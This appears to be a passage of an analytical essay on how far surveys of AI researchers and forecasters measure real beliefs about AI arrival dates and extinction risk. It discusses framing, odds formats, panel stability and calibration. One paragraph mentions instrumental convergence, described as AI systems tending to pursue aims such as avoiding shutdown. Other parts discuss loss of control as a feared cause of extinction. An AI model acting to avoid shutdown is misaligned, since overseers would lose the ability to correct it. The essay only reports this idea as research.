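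The ESPAI question about controlling AI has this structure. AI could also cause extinction if people kept control of it and used it to make a weapon, so extinction through loss of control should be no more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the median answer for loss of control was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. The 2022 round found the same pattern in smaller groups, with a median of 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for AI advances in general, and means of 20.5 and 15.7 per cent. Chance is unlikely to have produced this pattern twice.

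Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent", which is fair given how widely individuals differ. But the answers are in the wrong order. This could be because loss of control gives people a cause to imagine, as the dam does. The phrase may also sound more frightening than "AI advances", as the attitude reading would suggest. Or some people may have misread the long question, which begins by asking for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and estimated the chance of losing control instead of the chance of extinction.

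A milestone that covers more abilities is harder to reach and therefore less likely to be reached by any given date, so its forecast date should be later. ESPAI's date for surgeons is later than its date for all tasks, which is the same error as giving the dam collapse a higher probability than any flood.

The XPT has a similar puzzle. The experts' median forecast was a 45.5 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but the median in the follow-up survey was only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The two answers could be consistent if Bostrom would accept something less. The groups also differed, since at most 14 of the 59 experts who answered the follow-up question had made forecasts about Bostrom.

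### A horizon test for arrival dates

ESPAI could run the missing test with the respondents it already has. In 2023, 837 people estimated the chance that machines could do all tasks within 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers could split a group of that size into three and ask each third about a single period instead. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points, groups of 279 would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 7-point difference between two periods. A separate group would still be asked about all three periods for comparison.

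If researchers have settled beliefs, groups that are each asked about one period should give about the same medians as researchers who see all three. If their answers express a feeling about AI, the three medians should be close together, because the feeling doesn't depend on the period. If researchers construct their answers when asked, the medians should rise with the length of the period, but less steeply than when respondents can compare periods. In that case, asking some respondents to first describe what would have to happen within the period should make the rise steeper.

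Flat answers alone would not show that feelings were responsible, as the Syria question illustrates, so it would help to ask about several milestones. Someone reasoning about time should raise her probability very little for extra years if she is already almost certain that the milestone will be reached within ten, and much more if she expects it in about thirty. If an extra decade instead added the same number of percentage points to every milestone, this would suggest that researchers were treating time as one more feature of the description, as people treated the size of a decline in Kahneman and Ritov's study of animal populations.

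## Percentages against odds

The options on a questionnaire can change people's answers even when they are reporting their own behaviour. *Response scales* (Schwarz, Hippler and Deutsch, 1985), the classic demonstration, describes two experiments, one with 132 adults and one with 79 employees, in which people ticked a box to show how much television they watched each day. The boxes ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours" for some people, and from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours" for others. Both scales covered every possible amount, so anyone could answer either one truthfully.

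People who saw the lower range reported watching less television and thought the average person watched less. In the first experiment they rated television as more important in their own lives, and in the second they were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities. Someone who watches three hours a day has to tick the top box on the lower-range scale but a box near the bottom on the higher-range one. If she assumes the middle boxes describe ordinary people, she looks like a heavy viewer only on the lower-range scale.

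Schwarz (1990) treats a survey interview as a conversation. Listeners normally assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason, so respondents take the researcher's choice of answer boxes as a hint about what is usual. This response-scale effect resembles anchoring, and neither requires respondents to have feelings about the subject. The viewers were trying to report an actual number of hours that they couldn't remember exactly.

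### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A much larger effect appeared in a side project of the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 1 per cent for superforecasters and 6 per cent for experts.

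The researchers then went back to people from the same sample with ten examples of known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | Ratio |
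|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 750,000-fold drop therefore concerns extinction from any cause, as Yarrow reports. Grace mentions it while discussing AI risk, so a reader could easily take it to be about AI alone, though the estimates for AI fell almost as much.

The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. People seem to have had some idea of how the risks compared, but the size of both estimates depended on how the researchers asked, which again looks like coherent arbitrariness.

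The experiment can't show whether the odds or the examples made the difference, because both changed together. Odds alone might lower the answers somewhat. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk less alarming as "5%" than as "5 in every 100", so someone who wants to convey the same alarm would give a smaller chance in odds. This seems unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000, so the examples probably account for most of the difference. People had also answered once before and may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first number was too high.

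Readers of the institute's announcement suggested ways to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. One group could give percentages after seeing the chances of rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003 per cent for lightning. Another could give odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

Karger describes a partial test in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview. When his team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. They seem to have used the bottom of the scale to mean "as unlikely as things get", wherever the researchers put it. Karger says they might be badly miscalibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they were just trying to say that, they had a steady opinion about the risk but no particular probability in mind.

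The odds answers are no more believable as literal forecasts. If a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction over 78 years stayed constant, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Mammal species typically last about a million. Humans may well be hardier than most mammals, but few of the graduates can have meant to claim that much. People also sometimes misread odds, taking 1 in 700 for a larger risk than 1 in 500.

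These results come from members of the public answering a question about extinction. None of them gave a date for the arrival of AI, and when Karger spoke in 2024, his team had not yet tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That reasoning is plausible for the people who entered the tournament but less reassuring for ESPAI, since few of its respondents had thought extensively even about when such AI might arrive.

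### Can 5 per cent mean almost nothing?

ESPAI's best-known result, a median chance of 5 per cent that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something similar, is open to the same doubt. Grace defends it with several arguments. The first is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 per cent, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5.

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* provides some evidence that many people who consider extinction very unlikely choose the bottom of a percentage scale. In July 2018, 395 people in the United States typed in their estimate of the percentage chance that humans would die out within 100 years. The median was 5 per cent, but 20 per cent of people typed 0, 12 per cent typed 1, and only 4 per cent typed a number in between.

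But Grace's argument assumes that people start with a tiny number and round it. They may instead start with a sense that something is unlikely and look for a number that sounds right. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then offered about 15 per cent.

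Some people who answered 5 per cent or more in Karger's survey probably later gave a chance as small as one in several million, though the medians don't prove it. Everyone who gave a tiny chance the second time could have been below 5 per cent the first time, but that would require almost everyone in the lower half to have moved that far and almost nobody in the upper half.

Grace also asks how to read the higher answers. If 5 per cent means less than 1, does 10 per cent mean less than 2, and what does 50 per cent mean? This is a strong argument that many researchers see a real danger. Some of the 50s may mean "no idea", but hardly anyone would write 50 for one in a million. However, the argument supports the mean better than the median. In the general version of the 2023 question, 47 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, and the mean was 16.2 per cent. If every answer below 10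 per cent really stood for zero, the median would fall from 5 per cent to zero, while the mean would stay above 10. In the version about losing control of AI, 51 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, so the same correction would leave the median at 10.

She also replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once. That may be true of the switch to odds, but median estimates of extinction risk had varied almost as much before. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* mentions several surveys that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017. People chose the chance of extinction within 50 years from a list of eighteen options, six of them below 1 per cent. Two samples of more than 200 people saw the same wording, but the median was 1 per cent in one and 0.00001 per cent in the other.

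The means in Greenberg's surveys stayed between 11 and 18 per cent. Probably about half of the respondents chose one of the tiny options, so a slightly different mix of people was enough to move the median between the tiny answers and the larger ones. His results don't replicate Karger's, but they show how unreliable a median can be when the scale includes very small numbers.

Grace's last argument is that if thinking about rare events made people lower their estimates, those who had thought most about AI should give the lowest ones. Instead, researchers who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. But worry leads people to think about a subject, so this group probably includes more people who were worried to begin with. Thinking about social effects also doesn't give people practice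 in telling 1 per cent from one in a million.

She also reports that people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5 per cent as everyone else. She uses this, convincingly, to show that worried volunteers did not inflate the result. But it also raises doubt about whether the answers measure beliefs, since they may owe little to reflection.

Other critics object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear AI. He declined to take part and doubts that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, partly because the survey did not specify how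 AI would cause extinction.

Dietterich's doubt that the answers reflect careful analysis is hard to dismiss, and Grace largely concedes it. She calls the answers rough estimates, but defends collecting them because policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. Van Erven's proposed change might not help, since answers were higher when the question named loss of control as a cause. But neither critic shows that respondents privately thought the risk was negligible.

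### The same number every time

Across three rounds and four wordings, ESPAI has produced eight median probabilities for extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Six were 5 per cent and two were 10 per cent.

| Wording | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | | 5% | 5% |
| Loss of control causes it | | 10% | 10% |
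| AI advances cause it within 100 years | | | 5% |

Grace takes this as a sign that the finding is robust, and in some respects it is. The respondents in 2023 came from six publication venues instead of two. Also, on the question about extremely bad outcomes, unlike the others, respondents divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. If they had leaned towards equal shares, the answer would have drifted towards 20 per cent.

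However, round numbers make medians look steadier than opinions are. If most people choose from 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the median can stay at 5 while many of them change their minds. The college graduates gave 5 per cent for extinction from any cause by 2100, the 2018 respondents gave it for extinction within 100 years, and ESPAI's researchers gave it for extinction caused by AI, with no time limit in one version of the question. It would be a coincidence if three groups had worked out the same probability for these different events. More likely, they used 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

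People do not answer 5 per cent to every question, though. The graduates gave 2 per cent for AI, and the 2018 respondents gave 1 per cent for 50 years and 20 per cent for 500. A constant risk of 5 per cent per century would give about 23 per cent over 500 years, so their answers scaled quite well with the length of the period, at least when each person answered for all three periods.

Every version of ESPAI's extinction question asked for a percentage, so the steady answers could reflect either a stable belief or a habit of giving a small number. Connacher Murphy, replying to Yarrow, distinguished problems of measuring low probabilities from framing in general, which he sees as mainly a matter of phrasing. By that distinction, ESPAI has tested the phrasing of its extinction question several times but has hardly tested how it measures low probabilities. An easy first test would be to give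 a random quarter of respondents the 1-in-X format, with no examples.

### Small chances of early arrival

Research on how to ask about low probabilities is still at an early stage. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes the long-known problem that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to consider it. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can compare tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer.

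In 2024 Karger described a related experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that used risks with known frequencies. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. He demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true chance of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but it shows that examples can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

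No such check exists for extinction, and we cannot use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whose small probability to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up to the tournament, found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

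For arrival dates, the problem mostly affects the early end of the curve. People are familiar with even chances from tossing coins, so the odds experiment gives no particular reason to doubt a 50 per cent year such as 2047. There is more reason to doubt estimates of the chance that machines will do every task within two or three years. Grace and colleagues don't ask about probabilities below 10 per cent in one format or periods shorter than ten years in the other, so any smaller or earlier chance read off the published curve comes from the shape of the gamma distribution.

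Only the fixed-years format lets respondents enter a small probability, and their habit of answering in whole percentages hides large differences between small probabilities. In 2023 the median chance of automating all occupations within ten years was 0 per cent. Someone who rounds might enter that for a chance of 1 in 300 or one in a million, which a planner deciding whether to prepare would treat very differently. Rounding distorts the averaged curve less, because even if every respondent's answer changed from 1 per cent to one in a million, the average would fall by less than one percentage point. The early part of the curve depends mainly on respondents who give early arrival a substantial chance.

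Examples might help the doubters to be more precise, but the choice of examples would strongly affect the result. A list of lightning strikes and presidential births would probably lower the estimated chance of early arrival, while a list of tasks that AI mastered years before researchers expected would probably raise it.

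## What moves the answers: new evidence or feelings about AI

A belief about AI should change when AI systems do something unexpected, and an attitude should change when people's hopes or fears do. But one person's answer can also vary when nothing relevant has happened, and we need to know by how much before we can tell what changes the dates researchers give.

### Asking the same people again

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same Americans' answers to political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so overall opinion hardly moved. Polls that drew a new sample each time would have made the public's views look steady.

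Converse also found that answers four years apart were typically as closely related as answers two years apart, which gradual changes of mind would not produce. Suppose the correlation between people's answers is 0.4 from 1956 to 1958 and again from 1958 to 1960. If opinions are drifting, the correlation over all four years should be about 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If opinions are fixed and the answers are merely noisy, it should still be 0.4. In a simple model where true opinions drift and each answer adds unrelated noise, three interviews are enough to estimate how much of the variation in answers reflects true opinion:

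share = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.4, the share is also 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 is noise.

Converse proposed a starker model for some questions, in which one group had firm opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Half of the second group would give the same answer twice by chance, so if 30 per cent of people changed sides, about 60 per cent had no opinion to report.

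Others disagreed about the cause. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how vague the questions were and concluded that this vagueness explained nearly all the inconsistency. Zaller and Feldman (1992) thought people answer from whatever considerations come to mind. They report that only 45 to 55 per cent of people gave the same answer six months later, when about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* describes the source of the instability as still an open question.

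Two studies have each surveyed the same people more than once about AI's future and published a comparison of their answers. Each compares only two rounds, so it can show that answers changed but cannot separate changes of mind from noise.

### Forty-nine researchers, three years later

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They repeated the task question in the same words and format, and could match 49 people's answers between the two surveys. The group's combined date for even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be due to chance in a group of this size.

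The median answers show where the change came from.

| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Someone who kept the same calendar date in mind should have given a wait about three years shorter in 2019. The people who gave years came close to this for a 50% chance, moving from about 2063 to 2059. The people who gave probabilities should have raised them slightly, because each period now ended three years later. Instead, their median probabilities fell by half or more. A test on only the people who gave probabilities gives a p-value of 0.03, compared with 0.86 for those who gave years.

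With 22 people, the drop could be a fluke. If it was real, neither new evidence nor a change of mood probably explains it, since either should have affected both halves of a randomly divided group, and only one half became much more doubtful. A more likely explanation is that the probability format gives less stable answers.

These tests measure whether the group's answers shifted overall. Converse would also have wanted to know whether the people who gave the earliest dates in 2016 still gave the earliest dates in 2019.

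Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers in 2019. Each person forecast dates for only three of 22 narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, so each milestone received about 37 forecasts on average. A researcher's dates for these milestones should be related to her date for human-level AI if she has a general view of how fast AI is progressing, or a general enthusiasm for AI. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship. With so few forecasts per person, noise would hide a weak link, but the result doesn't support the idea that one feeling about AI underlies all of a person's dates.

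### The same panel after nine months

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's organisers asked panelists how important AI might be by 2040, rather than when it might arrive. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is for those of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for those of the millennium, such as agriculture.

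The Forecasting Research Institute had both answers from 264 experts and superforecasters. The average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Of all participants, 74 per cent gave a second forecast within one point of their first.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because one point separates electricity from agriculture and chance would also produce many near matches. If individual forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, 52 per cent of people would land within a point of their first answer even if their two answers were unrelated. On the same assumption, 74 per cent implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the two answers, which would be respectable for a survey question but far below what fixed opinions would produce.

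The remaining panelists moved by more than a point, with 15 per cent of the whole panel moving up and 11 per cent moving down. Much of this movement cancelled out, as it did among Converse's voters. All the panelists had lived through the same nine months of AI news. If that news had caused the large changes, we would expect most of them to go in the same direction, unless panelists interpreted it very differently.

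The small average rise may still be a response to evidence. Superforecasters moved most, while the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. A mood spread by the news should have reached the public too, whereas people who follow AI closely or practise revising forecasts would be more likely to respond to technical progress. But the superforecasters started below the experts, so they may just have been catching up.

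### Thirteen years, forty-eight years and one year

ESPAI surveys a new sample each time, so it cannot show whether individuals answer consistently. But each sample includes hundreds of people, so random variation in their answers largely cancels out, and a large shift in the average needs a common cause.

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which researchers gave AI even odds of being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Both shifts are very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding four publication venues in 2023 didn't cause them either, because researchers from the new venues gave almost the same date for all tasks as the others, and their date for all occupations differed by only about six years. Yet among the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change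 was one year.

The two large shifts are more consistent than they seem. In 2022, respondents expected it to take 38 years for AI to be able to do all tasks and 142 years for all occupations. Both waits then shrank by 34 per cent. This would happen if researchers had decided that progress would be about one and a half times as fast as they had thought, whatever end point they imagined.

The narrower tasks do not fit this pattern. A cut of a third would have brought a task nine years away three years closer instead of one. If a task ten years away comes one year closer, progress seems about 11 per cent faster than expected. The same speed-up would bring a milestone 38 years away only about four years closer, so the other nine years of its shift need another explanation.

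Researchers may have learned from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys, that a single system could write essays, explain code and answer questions on almost any subject. That evidence of generality is more relevant to forecasts for "every task" than to forecasts for any one task. Alternatively, feelings about AI may have more influence on forecasts of a distant milestone, because people have fewer facts to constrain their answers.

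### Evidence or mood

We would expect most dates to move if ChatGPT had only made researchers more excited or more anxious, but the dates for language tasks should have moved most if they treated it as evidence. Grace and colleagues compare the typical waits people gave in 2022 and 2023, excluding the most extreme answers. These are some of their results for people who gave years.

| Milestone | Fall in the typical wait, in years | 95% interval |
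|---|---|---|
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Transcribe speech | 2.7 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Fold laundry | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Prove publishable theorems | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Automate truck driving | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Assemble LEGO | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |

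About one year of any fall in the forecasts is just the time that passed between the surveys. Forecasts fell by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32 tasks, and five of those seven involve language or speech. Chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. The forecast for the history essay was probably too near already to fall much. Forecasts for laundry, LEGO and trucks, about which chatbots provide little evidence, did not change.

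This is the best evidence in the ESPAI data that researchers respond to particular facts, but it isn't conclusive. The intervals are wide enough that the forecast for laundry could also have changed. The forecast for a humanoid robot winning a street race moved about three and a half years earlier too, with no obvious language-related reason.

The timing is harder to explain as a response to evidence. AI improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, but the date for all tasks moved by only one year, then by 13 years in little more than a year. Many of these researchers must have known about earlier language models. On Zaller and Feldman's account, ChatGPT may have changed answers partly by making progress easy to recall for people who already knew most of the facts. If so, dates should drift later again as the novelty fades, whereas a change based on evidence should last until new evidence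 arrives.

Fear is a poor explanation for the jump. Two widely publicised open letters in 2023 warned of the dangers of advanced AI and might have made human-level AI feel closer and more threatening. But respondents' average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The average for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly.

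Over a longer period, hopes and dates moved separately.

| ESPAI round | Even odds for all tasks | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 20% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 10% | 5% |

The median chance respondents gave to an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, while the median forecast date stayed about the same. The date then moved, but the median chances of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes did not change. Group medians can hide a link between individuals' forecasts and their hopes, so the next step is to compare the two for each respondent.

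### Do hopeful people give earlier dates?

Psychologists call judging facts by feelings the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane and three colleagues tested it in 2000 with technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits of nuclear power were high tended to rate its risks as lower, although the text did not mention risk. In other experiments, people's ratings of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed when they had to answer quickly. The researchers concluded that people base both judgments on a general good or bad feeling about the technology.

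ESPAI's respondents don't seem to consult only one such feeling. In 2023, 64 per cent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5 per cent chance. But the question can't measure the heuristic properly, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so raising one means lowering another.

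For the affect heuristic to predict dates, we have to add that people expect sooner what they would like to happen. Zhang and colleagues provide a direct test of this combination with their new sample of 2019. They scored each person's expectations from 2, if human-level AI was certain to be extremely good for humanity, to −2, if it was certain to be extremely bad:

E = 2p₁ + p₂ − p₄ − 2p₅

The probabilities run from p₁ for "extremely good" to p₅ for "extremely bad", and a neutral outcome counts as zero. The researchers then used E, along with other facts about 289 respondents, to predict the logarithm of the wait for even odds. The coefficient was −0.028, with a standard error of 0.123. Each additional unit of expected benefit was associated with a wait about 3 per cent shorter, with a margin of error from 24 per cent shorter to 24 per cent longer.

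Whether the survey asked for years or probabilities mattered far more. People asked for years predicted waits about 43 per cent shorter than people asked for probabilities (a coefficient of −0.570). Zhang and colleagues report the waits as 57 per cent shorter, but 57 per cent is the fraction that remains. They also warn that no result in this analysis would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The format effect is still credible because the format was randomly assigned and the same effect appeared in three rounds of ESPAI.

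The test is evidence against simple wishful thinking, but it would miss a pattern in which both hopeful and frightened people give early dates, because the two groups would cancel out. The people surveyed in 2016 and recontacted in 2019 provide a little more evidence. Their average expectations of good or harm were practically unchanged, so a change in hopes did not cause any change there was in their dates.

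Grace and colleagues do not report whether individuals' dates were related to their hopes or fears, but their anonymised data are public. All respondents in 2023 received the question about good and bad outcomes, so an analyst could repeat the test with the roughly 1,700 people who estimated when AI could do all tasks. The test should include both E and p₁ + p₅, the total probability of extreme outcomes, and should analyse the two answer formats separately. If neither measure predicted the date, the attitude reading would be much less convincing. A link between p₁ + p₅ and the date would be harder to interpret, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful has good reason to expect both early arrival and extreme consequences.

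The 2023 survey also asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about the future. Of those who answered, 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster progress. A preferred pace is closer to a wish than an estimated probability of a good outcome is, so comparing it with respondents' forecast dates would be a better test of wishful thinking.

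### Who gives early dates

Education in Asia is the most consistent predictor of an early forecast. In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than everyone else did, and the 2016 and 2022 rounds showed a difference in the same direction. In the 2019 survey, people educated in Asia predicted waits nearly 40 per cent shorter than people educated in North America did. This gap hardly changed when the analysis also accounted for how much benefit respondents expected from AI and several facts about their work.

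A warmer attitude to AI would not explain all the answers from respondents educated in Asia. In 2023, they gave a higher median chance of an extremely good outcome than those educated in North America (15 per cent against 10) and, on a separate question, a higher median chance of human extinction or something similar (10 per cent against 5). A warmer attitude should have raised the first figure and lowered the second. The combination fits a belief that AI will be powerful and will arrive soon, although it doesn't explain why that belief is more common among people educated in Asia. Different habits in answering surveys could also contribute.

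Employers seem to affect forecasts less than the money and careers at stake in industry would suggest. In 2019, academics predicted waits about 19 per cent longer than people in industry did, a difference well within the margin of error. In 2023, neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the dates respondents gave.

Two of Grace and colleagues' tables seem to conflict about researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In one, 71 per cent of them gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. The other gives a median chance of 5 per cent for both groups. If the tables describe the same people, both cannot be right, because the first group's median would have to be above 10 per cent. Someone should recalculate the figures from the public data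 before using them to argue that reflection makes researchers more worried.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in agreement.

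Field suggests that some scepticism about risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the causation could easily be reversed, since worried people read about safety. About 9 per cent of the sample worked on AI safety, and a small group that knows the terms and worries about the risk could produce much of a correlation this size.

He also tried to change people's minds. Each participant read one of four passages chosen at random, including a sober argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid story about the near future, and a magazine article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. Views hardly changed in any group. The story should have changed the answers if they reflected feelings, and the argument, if it was sound, should have changed them if they reflected beliefs. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so it could have missed modest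 effects.

People's preferences were more closely related to their beliefs. Field found that those who favoured building AGI soon were much more likely to agree that people can always switch off AI systems that misbehave. Views about risk were also related to agreement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but that statement combines a date with a judgment about worry. Someone could reject it because she expects AGI soon, or because she thinks a danger sixty years away deserves attention now. In the 2019 survey, where people gave dates separately from their judgments of good and harm, the dates were almost unrelated to the judgments.

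### Within the forecaster's lifetime

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found no sign that forecasters place AI just early enough to see it themselves, as critics sometimes say they do. The paper compared the dates in a collection of published predictions with how long each forecaster could expect to live, and looked for clustering near the end of that span. Such clustering would have been a clear case of feelings determining the date, since a forecaster's age is not evidence about progress in AI.

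The survey data also show no clear sign that researchers choose dates within their own lifetimes. If they did, older researchers should expect AI sooner. In the 2019 data, years since a first degree, a rough guide to age, did not significantly predict the date.

Armstrong and Sotala's paper became better known for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. This seemed to show that working on AI gave people no useful information about when it would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had used a column labelled "expert authority" to identify experts, but it recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney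 Brooks, appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups clearly differ. This rules out the argument that expertise makes no difference to people's dates, but it doesn't show that expertise makes the dates more accurate. Researchers working on general AI give dates closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers. They may know more about the prospects for general AI, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed. The data also include only predictions that people chose to publish, and someone who expects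 little progress for a century has less reason to publish one.

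## Forecasts that can now be checked

Groups of experts give different dates, and only outcomes can show which dates are more accurate. ESPAI's first forecasts are now ten years old, and several groups have since made shorter-term forecasts about AI. We can now compare some of these forecasts with what has happened.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. She discriminates well if the events she considers more likely happen more often or, when she gives dates, if milestones come in roughly the order she expects.

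These are separate skills. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each forecast whether AI will reach ten milestones by a deadline, and it reaches five.

| | Forecasts | Outcome | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 reached | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of 5 and 1 of 5 reached | Perfect | Good | 0.16 |
| Carla | 40% for five, 10% for five | 5 of 5 and 0 of 5 reached | Poor | Perfect | 0.185 |

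The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Carla expected far too little progress, but she scores better than Anna because she knew which milestones were within reach.

A general feeling about AI should shift all of a person's forecasts in the same direction. An enthusiast might halve every predicted wait and a sceptic might double it, but the milestones would stay in the same order. Feelings can therefore make someone's forecasts badly calibrated, but they can't easily explain a correct order. Getting the order right takes some knowledge of what is hard for machines, though not necessarily expert knowledge, since most people would guess that AI will win at poker before it writes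 a bestseller.

### The milestones of 2016

Besides the questions about all tasks and all occupations, the 2016 ESPAI asked when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, meaning that a leading lab could reach them within a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues noted at the time that these forecasts would eventually help show how reliable the experts were.

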